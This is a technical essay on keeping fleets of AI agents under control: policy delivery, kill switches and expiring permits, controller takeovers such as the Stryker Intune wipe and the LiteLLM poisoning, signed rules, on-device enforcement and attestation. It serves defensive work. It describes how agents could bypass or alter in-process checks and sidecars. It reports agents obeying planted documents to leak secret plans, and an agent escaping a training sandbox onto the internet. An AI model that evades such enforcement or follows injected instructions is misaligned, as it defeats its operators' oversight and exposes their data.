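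The proof covers any policy that refers to two or more computers in different groups. A second proof covers policies that forbid two pairs of computers from ever sharing a link. Under these policies, a controller may be unable to determine which of two distant links has broken, and therefore which route to leave free.

The payroll leak described earlier has much the same structure. Suppose the sales agent's laptop can reach the mail server but has lost contact with the store that records where each value came from. The laptop's decision point then cannot determine whether the budget report contains salaries, so it can either block all reports or send them all and risk the leak.

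There are ways around the theorem, and Panda and colleagues stress that it was not meant to discourage enforcing such policies. One controller can be responsible for both computers. The network can give each customer a fixed block of addresses, so a controller can apply the rule to the whole block. Or each packet can carry a label that identifies its sender. Labels look the most useful for agents. If the finance agent's software marked the report as containing payroll data, and the mark travelled with the file, the sales agent's laptop could refuse the e-mail even when offline. The mark would have to survive copying and editing, which is hard to ensure.

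The theorem assumes that the policy stays the same, so it doesn't directly apply to delivering new rules. If the policy can change, a device that receives nothing from its controller cannot detect whether a new rule has been issued.

*CAP for Networks* also leaves out what happens when two controllers change the rules at once. *A Distributed SDN Control Plane for Consistent Policy Updates* (2013) proves that no method can keep updates consistent when even one controller may crash, if the switch's ports, where the rules apply, offer only separate "read" and "write" operations. The port has to read the old rules and replace them in one indivisible step. Otherwise, a controller might read the rules, stall for a minute, and then write back a version that erases another controller's changes. The same thing can happen to a fleet with two administrators. A sensible precaution is for each update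 to state which version it replaces, and for the device to reject the update if it has a different version.

Panda, Zheng and colleagues argue in *SCL* that controllers do not need strong consistency, meaning agreement before they act, to handle unplanned changes in a network. They propose a weaker standard called eventual correctness. For a fleet of agents, a standard like this would suit routine changes better than urgent ones, because a later correction cannot undo a data leak.

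### How web browsers handled the same problem

Browser developers have worked on a smaller version of this problem for decades. A web certificate is a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular site. If someone steals the key, the issuing authority can revoke the certificate, but notice of the revocation must then reach browsers everywhere.

For years, many browsers checked a site's certificate with the authority's server while connecting. When the server didn't respond, they usually connected anyway, because refusing to connect would have let one authority's outage take down all its customers' sites. But an attacker able to use a stolen key could often block the check too. In 2012 the Google engineer Adam Langley compared this to a seat belt that snaps when you crash. At the time, Chrome was dropping most online checks in favour of a list of important revocations that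 Google sent to browsers in advance. Firefox later moved to a compressed list that covers far more certificates.

The other change was to make certificates expire sooner. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate issuer, closed its online checking service in August 2025 and issued its first six-day certificates the same year. Industry rules lowered the maximum life of a new public certificate to 200 days in March 2026 and will lower it to 47 days in 2029. If a key with a six-day certificate is stolen, a browser that never receives notice of the revocation still stops trusting the key within a week.

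Browsers needed only one yes-or-no fact about each certificate, and a list of those facts is small enough to send to every browser. A decision point for agents has a harder job, because whether an agent may e-mail a report can depend on the text, the recipient and what other agents did that morning. The browser precedent therefore applies better to credentials and stop commands, where the question is also yes or no, than to policy in general.

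### Stopping an agent

A new rule changes what an agent may do next, while a stop command is meant to end its work. If the command is sent with rule updates, it arrives as slowly as they do. For example, Claude Code's Remote Control feature lets users steer a session from another device. According to Anthropic, when an organisation turns the feature off, connected sessions disconnect when they next refresh its policy, which happens about once an hour. A company that wants to stop an agent within seconds needs a separate channel for stop commands.

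It also has to choose what to stop:

| Method | Where the order has to arrive | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | The device that runs the agent | Jobs the agent started on other machines |
| Cut off the model | The gateway or provider that connects the agent to its model | Commands already running; an agent that can use another model |
| Revoke credentials | Every service that accepts them | Work on the device that needs no credentials |
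| Let permission expire | Nowhere | Everything, until the expiry time |

The most direct way to stop an agent is to end its process, but this needs a working link to the device and software there that carries out the command. Cutting off the agent's access to its model can work even when the device doesn't respond to commands. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) advertises that its AI Kill Switch can "terminate rogue agents at the root". At its launch on 3 November 2026, the product could only block an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). CrowdStrike plans to add a way to end the agent on the device itself, but has given no date.

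That method works poorly on an agent built to survive a lost connection. In *Disconnected but resilient*, Meyer and Larmanjat (2026) advise Google's customers to give drones, vehicles and robots a smaller onboard model that takes over when the link to the large cloud model fails. If the software treats a blocked gateway like any other lost link, a kill switch would only move the agent onto its backup model. Meyer and Larmanjat also want operators to be able to halt rogue agents that are disconnected, but they don't explain how the order would reach them. The most likely methods are a physical switch, a nearby controller on the local network, or a permission that expires.

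A drone may fall if its software simply stops. Meyer and Larmanjat recommend fixed safety checks between the model and its tools that force the agent into a safe state when it attempts something dangerous. A stop command should likewise bring a physical agent to a safe state, for example by making it land or hold still, and the device must be able to reach that state without help.

Revoking an agent's credentials leaves it running but takes away its access to outside services. In Meyer and Larmanjat's example, an agent that should export anonymous summaries tries to export raw video and instantly loses its credentials. Revocation takes effect instantly only at services that check with the issuer on every request. A service that accepts a signed token without checking keeps accepting it until the token expires. Browsers had the same problem with certificates whose keys had been stolen.

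Expiring permits let a controller stop an agent without delivering an order. The controller issues a permit that lasts a few minutes, which the agent must keep renewing, and stops the agent by refusing to renew it. HearthNet's smart-home permits already expire, although each covers only one operation. Suppose 10,000 agents hold five-minute permits and renew them every minute. The controller then handles about 167 renewals a second. An agent that can no longer renew its permit stops within five minutes, even if nobody can reach it. An outage of less than four minutes interrupts no agents, because each has at least four minutes left on its permit when the outage begins.

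Longer permits let agents keep working through longer outages but make stopping slower by the same amount. How much they help depends on how long each outage lasts. A server that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 526 minutes a year. Five-minute permits would prevent nearly all of the 87,600 lost agent-hours calculated above if that downtime came as 175 outages of three minutes each, but almost none if it came as one long failure.

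At the extreme, a permission lasts for a single action. CrowdStrike sells a product on this principle, and its chief technology officer, Elia Zaitsev, calls authorisation at a single point in time a "legacy approach" for autonomous agents. Checking every action lets the controller stop agents as quickly as possible, but it also makes each action depend on a connection again, so the fleet can no longer work through even a short outage.

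Expiry works only if the enforcement point has a clock that the agent cannot turn back and checks the permit before every action, including actions that stay on the device. A long job can also outlast its permit, so someone has to decide whether the system should let it finish, undo it or leave it half done.

A fast channel also doesn't help until someone decides to use it. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox. An automatic trigger would be quicker than a person, but a false alarm could then halt agents that were doing nothing wrong. With expiring permits, a fleet also halts if the controller goes silent, and someone who steals the controller's credentials can renew permits that its owner wanted to end.

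## When the controller is taken over

New rules and stop commands protect a fleet only while its owner controls the controller. A thief who steals one laptop from the company with 10,000 coding agents gets one agent and the credentials on that laptop, but an attacker who takes over the controller can give orders to all 10,000 agents. The laptops carry out the attacker's orders because they check only that an order came from the controller and has the right form.

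The thief doesn't have to break into a server. Signing in as an administrator is enough, which for Claude Code's server-managed settings means an Owner of the company's Claude account. Four kinds of damage can follow, and some are much easier to notice than others:

| Damage | Example in the coding fleet | When the owner would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | The thief copies the model keys stored on a gateway | Perhaps not until someone uses the keys |
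| Loosened rules | The thief removes the ban on reading password files | When someone reads the audit log, or after a leak |
| Harmful commands | The thief sends every laptop a hook that deletes files | Within minutes |
| Lost service | The thief shuts down the policy server, and agents that fail closed stop | Within minutes |

The owner can also cause the last kind of damage, since shutting down a stolen policy server stops the same agents.

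An attacker gains the most by taking over a policy server that decides on each action, because they can then approve any action immediately and read every description the agents send. If the devices apply the rules themselves, the attacker has to send them new rules and wait for those to arrive. Laptops that are offline keep the old rules, which gives them some protection. A home that runs HearthNet has no outside controller to take over, but an intruder in the home's own system could rewrite its policy file.

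### The Stryker attack

On 11 March 2026, an attack disrupted the Microsoft systems of Stryker, an American medical equipment maker with 56,000 employees. A source told the news site BleepingComputer that the attacker had compromised an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account. According to a copy of the report at Fixed Intel, the attacker then sent the wipe command in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, to nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC (1:00 to 4:00 a.m. at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan). Companies normally use this command to erase lost or returned devices. Some employees who had enrolled their own devices in the company's network lost personal data.

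Stryker has confirmed part of this account. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) describe a cyberattack on its internal Microsoft environment that disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. The company's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, later told investors that the attack wiped 40,000 laptops, MedTech Dive reported. He also mentioned other computers and people's phones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stryker takes temporary financial hit from cyberattack*. The figure of nearly 80,000 still comes only from the unnamed source, but the phones and other computers could account for the difference.

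The attackers very likely used Intune, but there is less official detail about this. Krebs on Security (2026) reported it on the day of the attack, also citing an unnamed source. Cisco Talos, a security research group, thought the attackers had probably gained access to Stryker's Intune console, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. A CISA alert (2026), to which Stryker and Microsoft contributed, treats the attack as a misuse of legitimate device-management software.

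The attackers, a group called Handala that the security company Palo Alto Networks links to Iran's intelligence ministry, said they had erased more than 200,000 systems and forced offices in 79 countries to close. Stryker has not confirmed either number, and its website listed employees in only 61 countries. Handala also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data, but investigators found no sign that any data had left Stryker's systems.

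Stryker had to correct its early statements that it had found no malware. On 23 March it reported that the attacker had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity, though the file could not spread. The wipes seem to have needed only Intune's normal functions.

Stryker did not restore its operations until the first week of April, and Whooley (2026) reported its announcement of a full recovery on 10 April. First-quarter sales grew 2.6%, compared with at least 10% in every quarter of the previous year. MedTech Dive reported that, after the second quarter, Lobo expected the order backlog to become manageable only by the end of the third.

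Many of Stryker's products kept working because they did not depend on the company's network. Its connected hospital beds had their own security and ran independently, and staff could plan some knee operations directly on its Mako surgical robots.

### What carries over to agents

The Stryker attacker took over a device-management system rather than a fleet of AI agents, but a fleet carries the same risk. Someone with one stolen account can turn a legitimate command against every device or agent that accepts it, faster than people are likely to respond. With hourly polling, an attacker's new rule would reach every running Claude Code session within an hour, which is less time than OpenAI took to stop a single agent.

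An attack on agents could also take longer to notice than a wiped laptop, because an agent with looser rules keeps doing its job. If the thief had removed the ban on outside uploads, a hidden instruction on a web page could make any agent that read it upload the access keys from its laptop.

Sometimes the device-management system is part of the agents' controller. For example, a company that uses endpoint-managed settings for Claude Code may deliver them through Intune. Anyone who takes over Intune can then rewrite the agents' rules. These settings are protected against the laptop's user, but not against someone with the company's administrator account.

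### Poisoned packages at LiteLLM

Central software for agents often stores credentials because it signs in to models and tools on the agents' behalf. For example, a company that routes all its agents through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to hundreds of language models, can keep its keys for those models in the gateway.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's but had no connection with the project.

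The attackers seem to have got in through Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM used to look for security flaws. Coopersmith made the connection on a security mailing list the same day, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026). In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, blame three weaknesses in its release system: every step ran in one shared environment, that environment held long-lived publishing credentials, and the system did not require a specific version of Trivy. When a compromised version of Trivy ran there, it could read the credentials, and the attackers used them to upload packages directly to PyPI.

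If a company installed or upgraded LiteLLM from PyPI while the poisoned code was there, the attackers could take every key the code found on the company's gateway. LiteLLM told affected users to replace all secrets on their machines. It reports no case in which the attackers signed in to a customer's running gateway and changed its rules.

Companies that used LiteLLM's official gateway image were not affected, since the image specifies exact package versions and did not include the poisoned ones. But the attackers might have been able to replace the image too, because the credentials for publishing it were in the same build environment.

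Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, whereas an NHS Digital alert gives 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, or about three hours. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the software up to 16:00, which is the safer period to check.

Dholakia and Jaff now want a waiting period before LiteLLM adopts new versions of other people's packages. A company could treat updates to its agents' software the same way. Waiting gives others time to discover a malicious release, but it also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

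### One altered guardrail file

There is less evidence about attackers who quietly loosen the rules. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) warn that if many agents share one guardrail file, an attacker who alters it weakens all of them at once. This is a plausible prediction, but they describe no observed case. To build their list of threats, they used a generative AI model to produce about 1,700 candidates from descriptions of multi-agent systems, and an expert then reviewed the candidates.

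Systems with this arrangement exist. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), each agent has its own list of permitted tasks, but all the agents share one central list of attack patterns, including common forms of prompt injection. When staff add a pattern, all the agents start to block it, and an intruder who deleted a pattern would remove that protection from all of them. The separate task lists might still catch some attacks, but a central registry manages those lists too.

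A deleted pattern is hard to notice because nothing stops working. One precaution is to send each enforcement point a few known attacks every day and raise an alarm if any get through. The system that sends them has to be separate from the controller, or the thief could turn it off as well.

### Narrow roles and a second approver

CISA's first recommendation after the Stryker attack was to give each administrator only the permissions they need, including limits on which devices they can command. If ten administrators each managed 1,000 of the 10,000 laptops, a thief with one of their accounts could reach only 1,000. But someone has to assign those permissions, and a thief who gets that person's account can grant themselves the rest. According to BleepingComputer, the Stryker attacker had this kind of power.

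CISA therefore also recommends phishing-resistant sign-in for administrators, such as a hardware key that works only with the genuine website. A fake login page then can't collect anything an attacker could use to sign in. Phishing-resistant sign-in doesn't help if malware on the administrator's computer takes over an open session.

The third recommendation is to turn on Intune's Multi Admin Approval for role changes as well as for wipes and scripts, so that a second administrator must approve each one. This should stop an attacker who has stolen one ordinary administrator account. An attacker who can create accounts and make them approvers can supply the second approval, so the list of approvers needs the same protection as the wipe command.

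Second approvers also make mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them unread. They also describe systems that carry out a request if nobody answers in time, which an attacker could exploit by submitting a request on a Friday evening. In Intune, unanswered requests expire instead of being carried out.

### How much a second approval helps

Suppose five administrators can change the fleet's policy, and each has a 2% chance of losing control of their account in a given year, independently of the others. If one account is enough to change the policy, the chance that a thief gets what they need is

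1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 9.6%

If a change needs two accounts, the chance is

1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> − (5 × 0.02 × 0.98<sup>4</sup>) ≈ 0.38%

The second approval makes a successful takeover 25 times less likely. The true probability could be even lower, because the company might discover the first theft before the second happens.

But real attacks are often not independent, because administrators at one company may use the same sign-in page and receive the same convincing e-mail. The table compares the independent case with two others. In the first, there is a 1% chance of a phishing campaign that fools each administrator with probability one half, and their other risks are reduced so that each person's total stays at 2%. In the second, an extreme case, a single failure, such as a stolen sign-in server, exposes all five accounts.

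| The thief controls | Independent risks | Shared phishing campaign | One failure exposes everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one account | 9.6% | 8.2% | 2% |
| At least two | 0.38% | 1.0% | 2% |
| At least three | 0.008% | 0.50% | 2% |

With the shared campaign, a second approval reduces the risk by a factor of eight, but a third approval only halves the remaining risk. In the extreme case, extra approvals make no difference. A company may therefore gain more from giving its approvers separate computers and different sign-in methods than from adding another approver.

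Requiring a second approval also delays an urgent stop. The fleet proposes 1,000 actions a second, so if an administrator needs 20 minutes to find a colleague, the agents propose another 1.2 million actions in that time. In the middle of the night, if each of the other four administrators has a 30% chance of answering within 20 minutes, there is a 24% chance that none of them does.

One solution is to let a single administrator stop agents or tighten their rules, but require two to restart them or loosen the rules. Someone who stole one administrator's account could then halt the fleet, which might be expensive, but could not put it to use. This works less well for machines that are dangerous to stop suddenly. A single administrator also shouldn't be able to order a wipe, since the company cannot undo it.

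### Signed rules and separate keys

Roles and approvals usually run inside the controller, so an attacker who takes over its software, and not just one account, may be able to skip them. Signatures move the final check to the device. Whoever writes the policy signs each version with a private key, and the device rejects any version whose signature doesn't match the public key it already holds. If the private key is kept off the controller, the attacker can withhold new rules or resend old ones but can't get the device to accept rules of their own. If the key is on the controller, the attacker can sign a bad policy and the device will accept it.

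LiteLLM has signed its gateway images since the attack. Dholakia and Jaff expect this to protect users even if someone steals the publishing credentials again. The protection depends on users checking the signatures and on LiteLLM keeping the signing key separate from those credentials.

The Update Framework, an open standard for distributing software, adds protection against old or withheld files. It divides the signing among four roles:

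| Role | What it signs | Where the key usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should trust for each role | Offline |
| Targets | The list of genuine files | Offline |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the lists belong together | On a server |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the newest, with an early expiry date | On a server |

A device accepts a new file only if the signatures from all four roles are valid. Each role can require several signatures, such as three from a group of five keys. An attacker who takes over the server gets the two keys stored there. They can use those keys to hide new files for a while, and sometimes to pass off old files as current, but they cannot approve a malicious file.

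An agent's policy is also a file, so the same method should work for policies. It works less well for stop commands, because someone has to fetch the offline keys first. A company could keep a separate key within reach for stopping agents, as long as that key cannot authorise anything else.

The root keys also allow recovery. If someone steals the targets keys, the owner can take the root keys out of a safe and sign a new list that excludes the stolen ones. The owner then has to deliver the list to the devices by a route the thief doesn't control. Stryker wrote that its teams had to "regain access" to their own environment, which suggests they had lost at least some access. Recovery keys help with that kind of problem, but they can't restore a wiped laptop.

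Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a similar separation for individual actions. One component proposes an action, another decides whether to allow it, a third issues the authorisation, and the enforcement point verifies that authorisation. Every action that passes has a verified authorisation, provided that the keys are not compromised and no action can bypass the enforcement point. The model is conceptual, with no supporting measurements. The deciding component also remains an attractive target, since an attacker who controlled it could obtain valid authorisations for harmful actions.

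### An insider who signs

A signature proves that someone with the key approved a rule, but that person may be dishonest. An administrator who wants to steal data already has one valid key. If the policy needs two signatures out of five, this insider needs only one of the other four accounts. With the same 2% risk for each account, the chance that a thief working with the insider compromises at least one of them is 1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup>, or 7.8%. That is 20 times the risk from an outsider. Requiring three signatures would reduce the insider risk to 0.23%.

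The insider may not need a stolen account, because an honest colleague might sign the bad policy. For example, the policy could add one address to a list of 200 approved upload sites, with a note saying the address belongs to a new backup provider. Nguyen and colleagues point out that approval screens often replace technical details with a harmless-sounding summary, so "Update customer record" may conceal a direct change to a live database. Once the colleague signs, the devices have no basis for rejecting the policy.

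Better review probably helps more here than extra signatures. Software can compare the old and new policies and list everything that only the new one permits, so the approver would see the added address. A delay before looser rules take effect gives other staff a chance to object. A staged release would expose fewer agents at first, and would also limit the harm from honest mistakes.

### Rules the controller cannot remove

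Fixed local rules can limit the damage even when an attacker has full use of the controller. For example, a laptop could refuse to upload any file that contains an access key, whatever the current policy allows. It would accept a change to that rule only if the change were signed with the offline root keys. The attacker could still stop the agent or misuse it in other ways, but could not order it to send out the access keys.

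Claude Code's approval step for new hooks is a weaker safeguard of this kind. In interactive sessions, a thief who sent out a malicious hook would need each developer to approve it, but many probably would, because they see the same prompt for genuine updates.

Fixed rules are harder to write for commands that are sometimes legitimate. Wiping each Stryker laptop took only one command, and a single wipe command is normal. A laptop can't detect that hundreds of others are receiving the same command every minute, so a limit on the number of wipes has to operate centrally. The safest place for the limit is a separate service that must countersign each wipe, because someone who takes over the controller could remove a limit inside it.

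The laptop does have some useful information of its own. If its owner unlocked it ten minutes ago, it probably isn't lost, so it could show a cancel button and wait an hour before wiping itself. But someone who stole the laptop while it was unlocked could cancel the wipe or use the hour to copy the data.

Mistakes in fixed rules are slow to correct. If staff can change a rule only at the machine and each visit takes 15 minutes, correcting it on 10,000 laptops takes 2,500 hours. A company should therefore have few fixed rules, and use them only to forbid actions it is confident it will never want.

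The rules also depend on the software that enforces them. Intune can install programs and run scripts on the laptops it manages, so a thief who controls Intune might replace the enforcement software with a version that has no fixed rules. To prevent this, the laptop has to protect that software from its own administrators, for instance by requiring a separate signature for every update.

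## Protecting enforcement on the device

Signed rules, expiring permits and fixed local limits work only if nobody has altered the enforcement point. Someone who can edit the hook on a laptop, or start the agent without it, can bypass the laptop's rules even if the company signed them. How much protection the hook needs depends on who might interfere with it.

### Who might interfere

The agent itself is the first threat to consider. It can do whatever its tools and its user's permissions allow, it works faster than any person, and a hidden instruction may have caused it to act against its user. However, it can't open the laptop's case to tamper with the hardware.

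A user without administrator rights can change their own files and settings but not the operating system. In the coding fleet, this user is more likely to be a hurried developer, annoyed that the hook keeps blocking something useful, than a criminal.

The owner of a machine, meaning whoever has administrator control, can replace any software on it, including the operating system. The owner could be a developer on a personal laptop, or a firm that offers an agent to the public and promises that a safety check screens every reply.

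Finally, someone with physical access to the hardware, such as a thief or a data centre technician, can open the machine and attach equipment to it.

These roles can merge: if a developer with administrator rights starts an agent, the agent may have full rights too.

### Degrees of separation

| Where the enforcement is | What the company has to trust | Whom it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The model's obedience | Nobody, reliably |
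| A check in the agent's process | All the code in that process | An agent that cannot run its own code there |
| A separate process or sidecar | The barrier between the two, and the absence of any route around the check | The agent |
| A program and rules that the operating system protects | The operating system and everyone with administrator rights | The agent, and a user without those rights |
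| A virtual machine around the agent | The host computer's software and its administrators | An agent with full rights inside the virtual machine, and a user without administrator rights on the host |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker and all the code in the protected area | An owner with full rights who attacks through software |

None of these measures reliably stops someone who has physical possession of the device. Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop that is switched off, but does much less for one that is running.

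Microsoft tested an agent whose only safeguard was safety rules in its prompt. It tried 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile, and the violation rate was 26.67%, which matches 12 of the 45 hostile prompts. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, got a worse result in a smaller test. Their agent was told not to leak data, but in all five trials it obeyed a planted document and sent top-secret plans to an outside address.

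A policy check in the agent's process doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. The Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that Microsoft announced in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), intercepts each action and compares it with the policy, usually in less than a tenth of a millisecond. But the policy engine and the agent share one trust boundary, which Microsoft's *Architecture* identifies as the Python interpreter that runs both. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* classes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware" rather than isolation by the operating system or hardware.

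Code in an interpreter can generally change other code in the same interpreter, so an agent that writes Python and runs it in the same process as a policy check could alter the check. A customer-service agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds cannot run such code, so a check in the same process may be enough for it.

For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container, which the operating system keeps apart from other programs, with the policy engine inside. This protects the rest of the machine from the agent, but the engine still shares the agent's container. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, Microsoft employee mosiddi (2026) describes a sidecar version, which puts the engine in a second container. An agent that took over its own container could then not rewrite the rules, but it might still act without consulting the sidecar unless the network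 settings send all its outgoing traffic through it.

Keeping credentials away from the agent makes bypassing enforcement less useful. In FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, the monitor can add a key to a web request after approving it. An agent that reached the same service by another route would not have the key.

All of this assumes someone has configured the check properly. With no policy loaded, Microsoft's toolkit allows every action by default, and its dashboard can still list the agent as "governed". The *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* recommends a strict mode for production, which blocks whatever the policy doesn't explicitly permit.

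A user can turn off a sidecar that runs under their own account. The operating system can prevent this if an administrator owns both the rules and the program that applies them. Locking only the rules isn't enough, because they don't affect an agent that starts without the hook. A lock that stops the user will normally stop the agent too. But developers often have administrator rights so that they can install tools, and the lock then protects very little.

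A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, avoids that conflict. The agent can have full rights inside it, while the enforcement point stays outside on the host computer. Containers are weaker because they normally share the core of one operating system, so a flaw there can expose all of them. However, an enforcement point outside a virtual machine may get little detail about activity inside it, such as which files the agent deletes. That matters less if the machine holds only a copy of the project, so a virtual machine is probably the best of the six options for coding agents.

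The owner of the host can still tamper with a virtual machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as an area that the processor isolates even from the operating system. An administrator can shut down a program in a TEE, but isn't supposed to be able to read or change it. Intel's SGX protects part of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Whole virtual machines are easier to use, but they put an entire operating system back inside the trusted area, whereas Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough to test.

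### What a proof of enforcement assumes

FORGE comes with a formal guarantee, which makes it a good test of what such guarantees cover. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, a monitor checks the policy against the graph. One rule is:

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

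An action is tainted if it depends on untrusted input, directly or through a chain of other events. It has a secret if it depends on sensitive data in the same way. An agent may send a customer a summary of a public document, but it may not send an e-mail that is tainted and has a secret, such as one that draws on both a stranger's document and a secret file.

The guarantee is that an action never happens if the policy denies it. Palumbo and colleagues argue that this follows from the design, provided that several conditions hold, but they don't prove the code correct line by line.

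The first condition is a sound monitor. The guarantee excludes any policy that lets an agent change the policy or the monitor's process. This condition is hard for coding agents to meet, because permission to run any shell command may let them change either one. It would also rule out a default in Microsoft's toolkit, where, according to mosiddi, an agent with a trust score of 900 or more out of 1,000 can modify policies.

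The monitor must also intercept every relevant action. FORGE's policy engine is a separate service, but the wrappers that call it are in the agent's software, and the guarantee doesn't cover channels without a wrapper. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% among agents that already used a simple defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The figure is 0.2% if we exclude attempts that FORGE blocked but the benchmark counted as successful. The remaining attacks were in the agent's final written reply, which the monitor did not check.

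The graph also has to be accurate. An extra link may only block a harmless action, but a missing link can hide a leak. If one tool starts several jobs at once, the monitor may have to decide before FORGE has recorded all their messages.

The last condition is a correct policy, which the proof does not help ensure. Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies on the same monitor. Agents completed 83.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without FORGE, 62.5% with one policy and 33.2% with the other, although the guarantee was equally valid for both policies. FORGE can also use a language model to translate written rules into formal ones. The model may leave out a condition, so someone has to compare the two versions before using the formal rules.

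Within these limits, the enforcement worked well. Without FORGE, agents in a system that researches drug side effects made 40 queries to a US drug-label database without the required approval over 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and they still got all 15 answers right because an agent that FORGE had refused could get approval and try again. Using a separate policy engine added little delay. With 32 agents running, the median decision took 0.72 ms, measured from the agent's side.

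### Attestation, step by step

A company with 10,000 laptops also needs evidence that the enforcement software on each one is still the version the company installed. An agent's credentials don't provide this evidence. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on machine identity, describes agents that could present valid credentials while running a compromised model on a tampered machine.

Attestation is signed evidence from a device about which software it is running. Suppose the company wants to give the key to its customer database only to laptops with an intact enforcement point:

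1. As the laptop starts, it measures its software. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each program it loads, and stores the results in protected hardware. Changing one line of the enforcement program changes its hash.
2. A server called the verifier sends the laptop a new random number. This fresh challenge prevents the laptop from replaying an answer it gave before someone tampered with it.
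3. The hardware signs the measurements and the random number with a key that ordinary software cannot read. Certificates link this key to the chip's maker.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with its list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, the company's credential service releases a database key that expires after an hour.

The final step uses the evidence to decide whether the laptop gets a new key. A developer can still remove the hook, but after the next restart the laptop fails the check and gets no new key. Withholding the key does not prevent actions that need no credential, such as deleting a local file.

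On a laptop, the protected hardware is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which *AI Identity* (2026) describes as dedicated hardware that records how the host started and how it is configured. A TPM doesn't isolate the programs it measures, so an owner with full rights might copy the database key once it reaches the laptop. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep the key inside its protected area.

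Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested attestation against a dishonest owner. They imagined a developer who tells the public that an open-source guardrail checks an agent's replies, and then skips the check. In their system, the guardrail runs in a TEE at AWS, and the developer loads the private agent into it afterwards. For each request x and reply r, the TEE signs the guardrail's measurement together with

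d = Hash(x, r)

A user can calculate the expected measurement from the public code and recompute d from the conversation. If both match, the reply came through that guardrail.

The checks caught all 210 simulated attacks: 10 with altered guardrail code, 100 with an altered attestation and 100 with an altered reply. These were simple changes, so the result mainly shows that the system works as designed. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation added a tenth of a second. The TEE server cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary server. For 10,000 agents with a server each, the total would be $1,920 an hour instead of $104.

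### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation brings back a central party. Whoever controls the verifier can approve a modified enforcement point, or lock out the whole fleet by rejecting the genuine one. If the verifier is down for longer than the credentials last, agents lose access to the database, the same trade-off as with expiring permits. The verifier's workload is small. Verifying an attestation took 5.1 ms in Jin and colleagues' test, so 10,000 laptops each renewing a key once an hour would occupy about 1.4% of one processor's time.

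Users in that test could verify attestations without a central server, but they still had to trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key.

Someone also has to keep the list of approved versions up to date. If the company takes 30 days to roll out an update, the verifier has to accept both the old and new versions during that time. If the update fixes a flaw in the enforcement point, a laptop can keep the flawed version for a month and still pass every check.

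A valid attestation also does not prove that the policy is good. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. The unsafe replies it missed would still have come with valid proofs. The researchers warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety, partly because a malicious developer can study the public guardrail and look for its mistakes.

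The measurement may not cover the policy. If it covered only the program files of Microsoft's toolkit, it would be the same whether the company had loaded 200 rules or none. Measuring the rules as well fixes this, but the verifier then needs a new approved value every time the rules change.

Measurements also usually describe software as it was when it loaded, so they may miss an attack that changes a program's behaviour later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes also attesting an agent's conduct by comparing its observed actions with limits derived from its authorised job. That would give the verifier more useful evidence, but someone still has to choose the right limits.

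Attestation may also fail to establish which machine is answering. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A client could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. A company can reduce the risk by keeping a register of its own devices' keys, so that a genuine chip in a stranger's machine doesn't pass.

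### When someone holds the hardware

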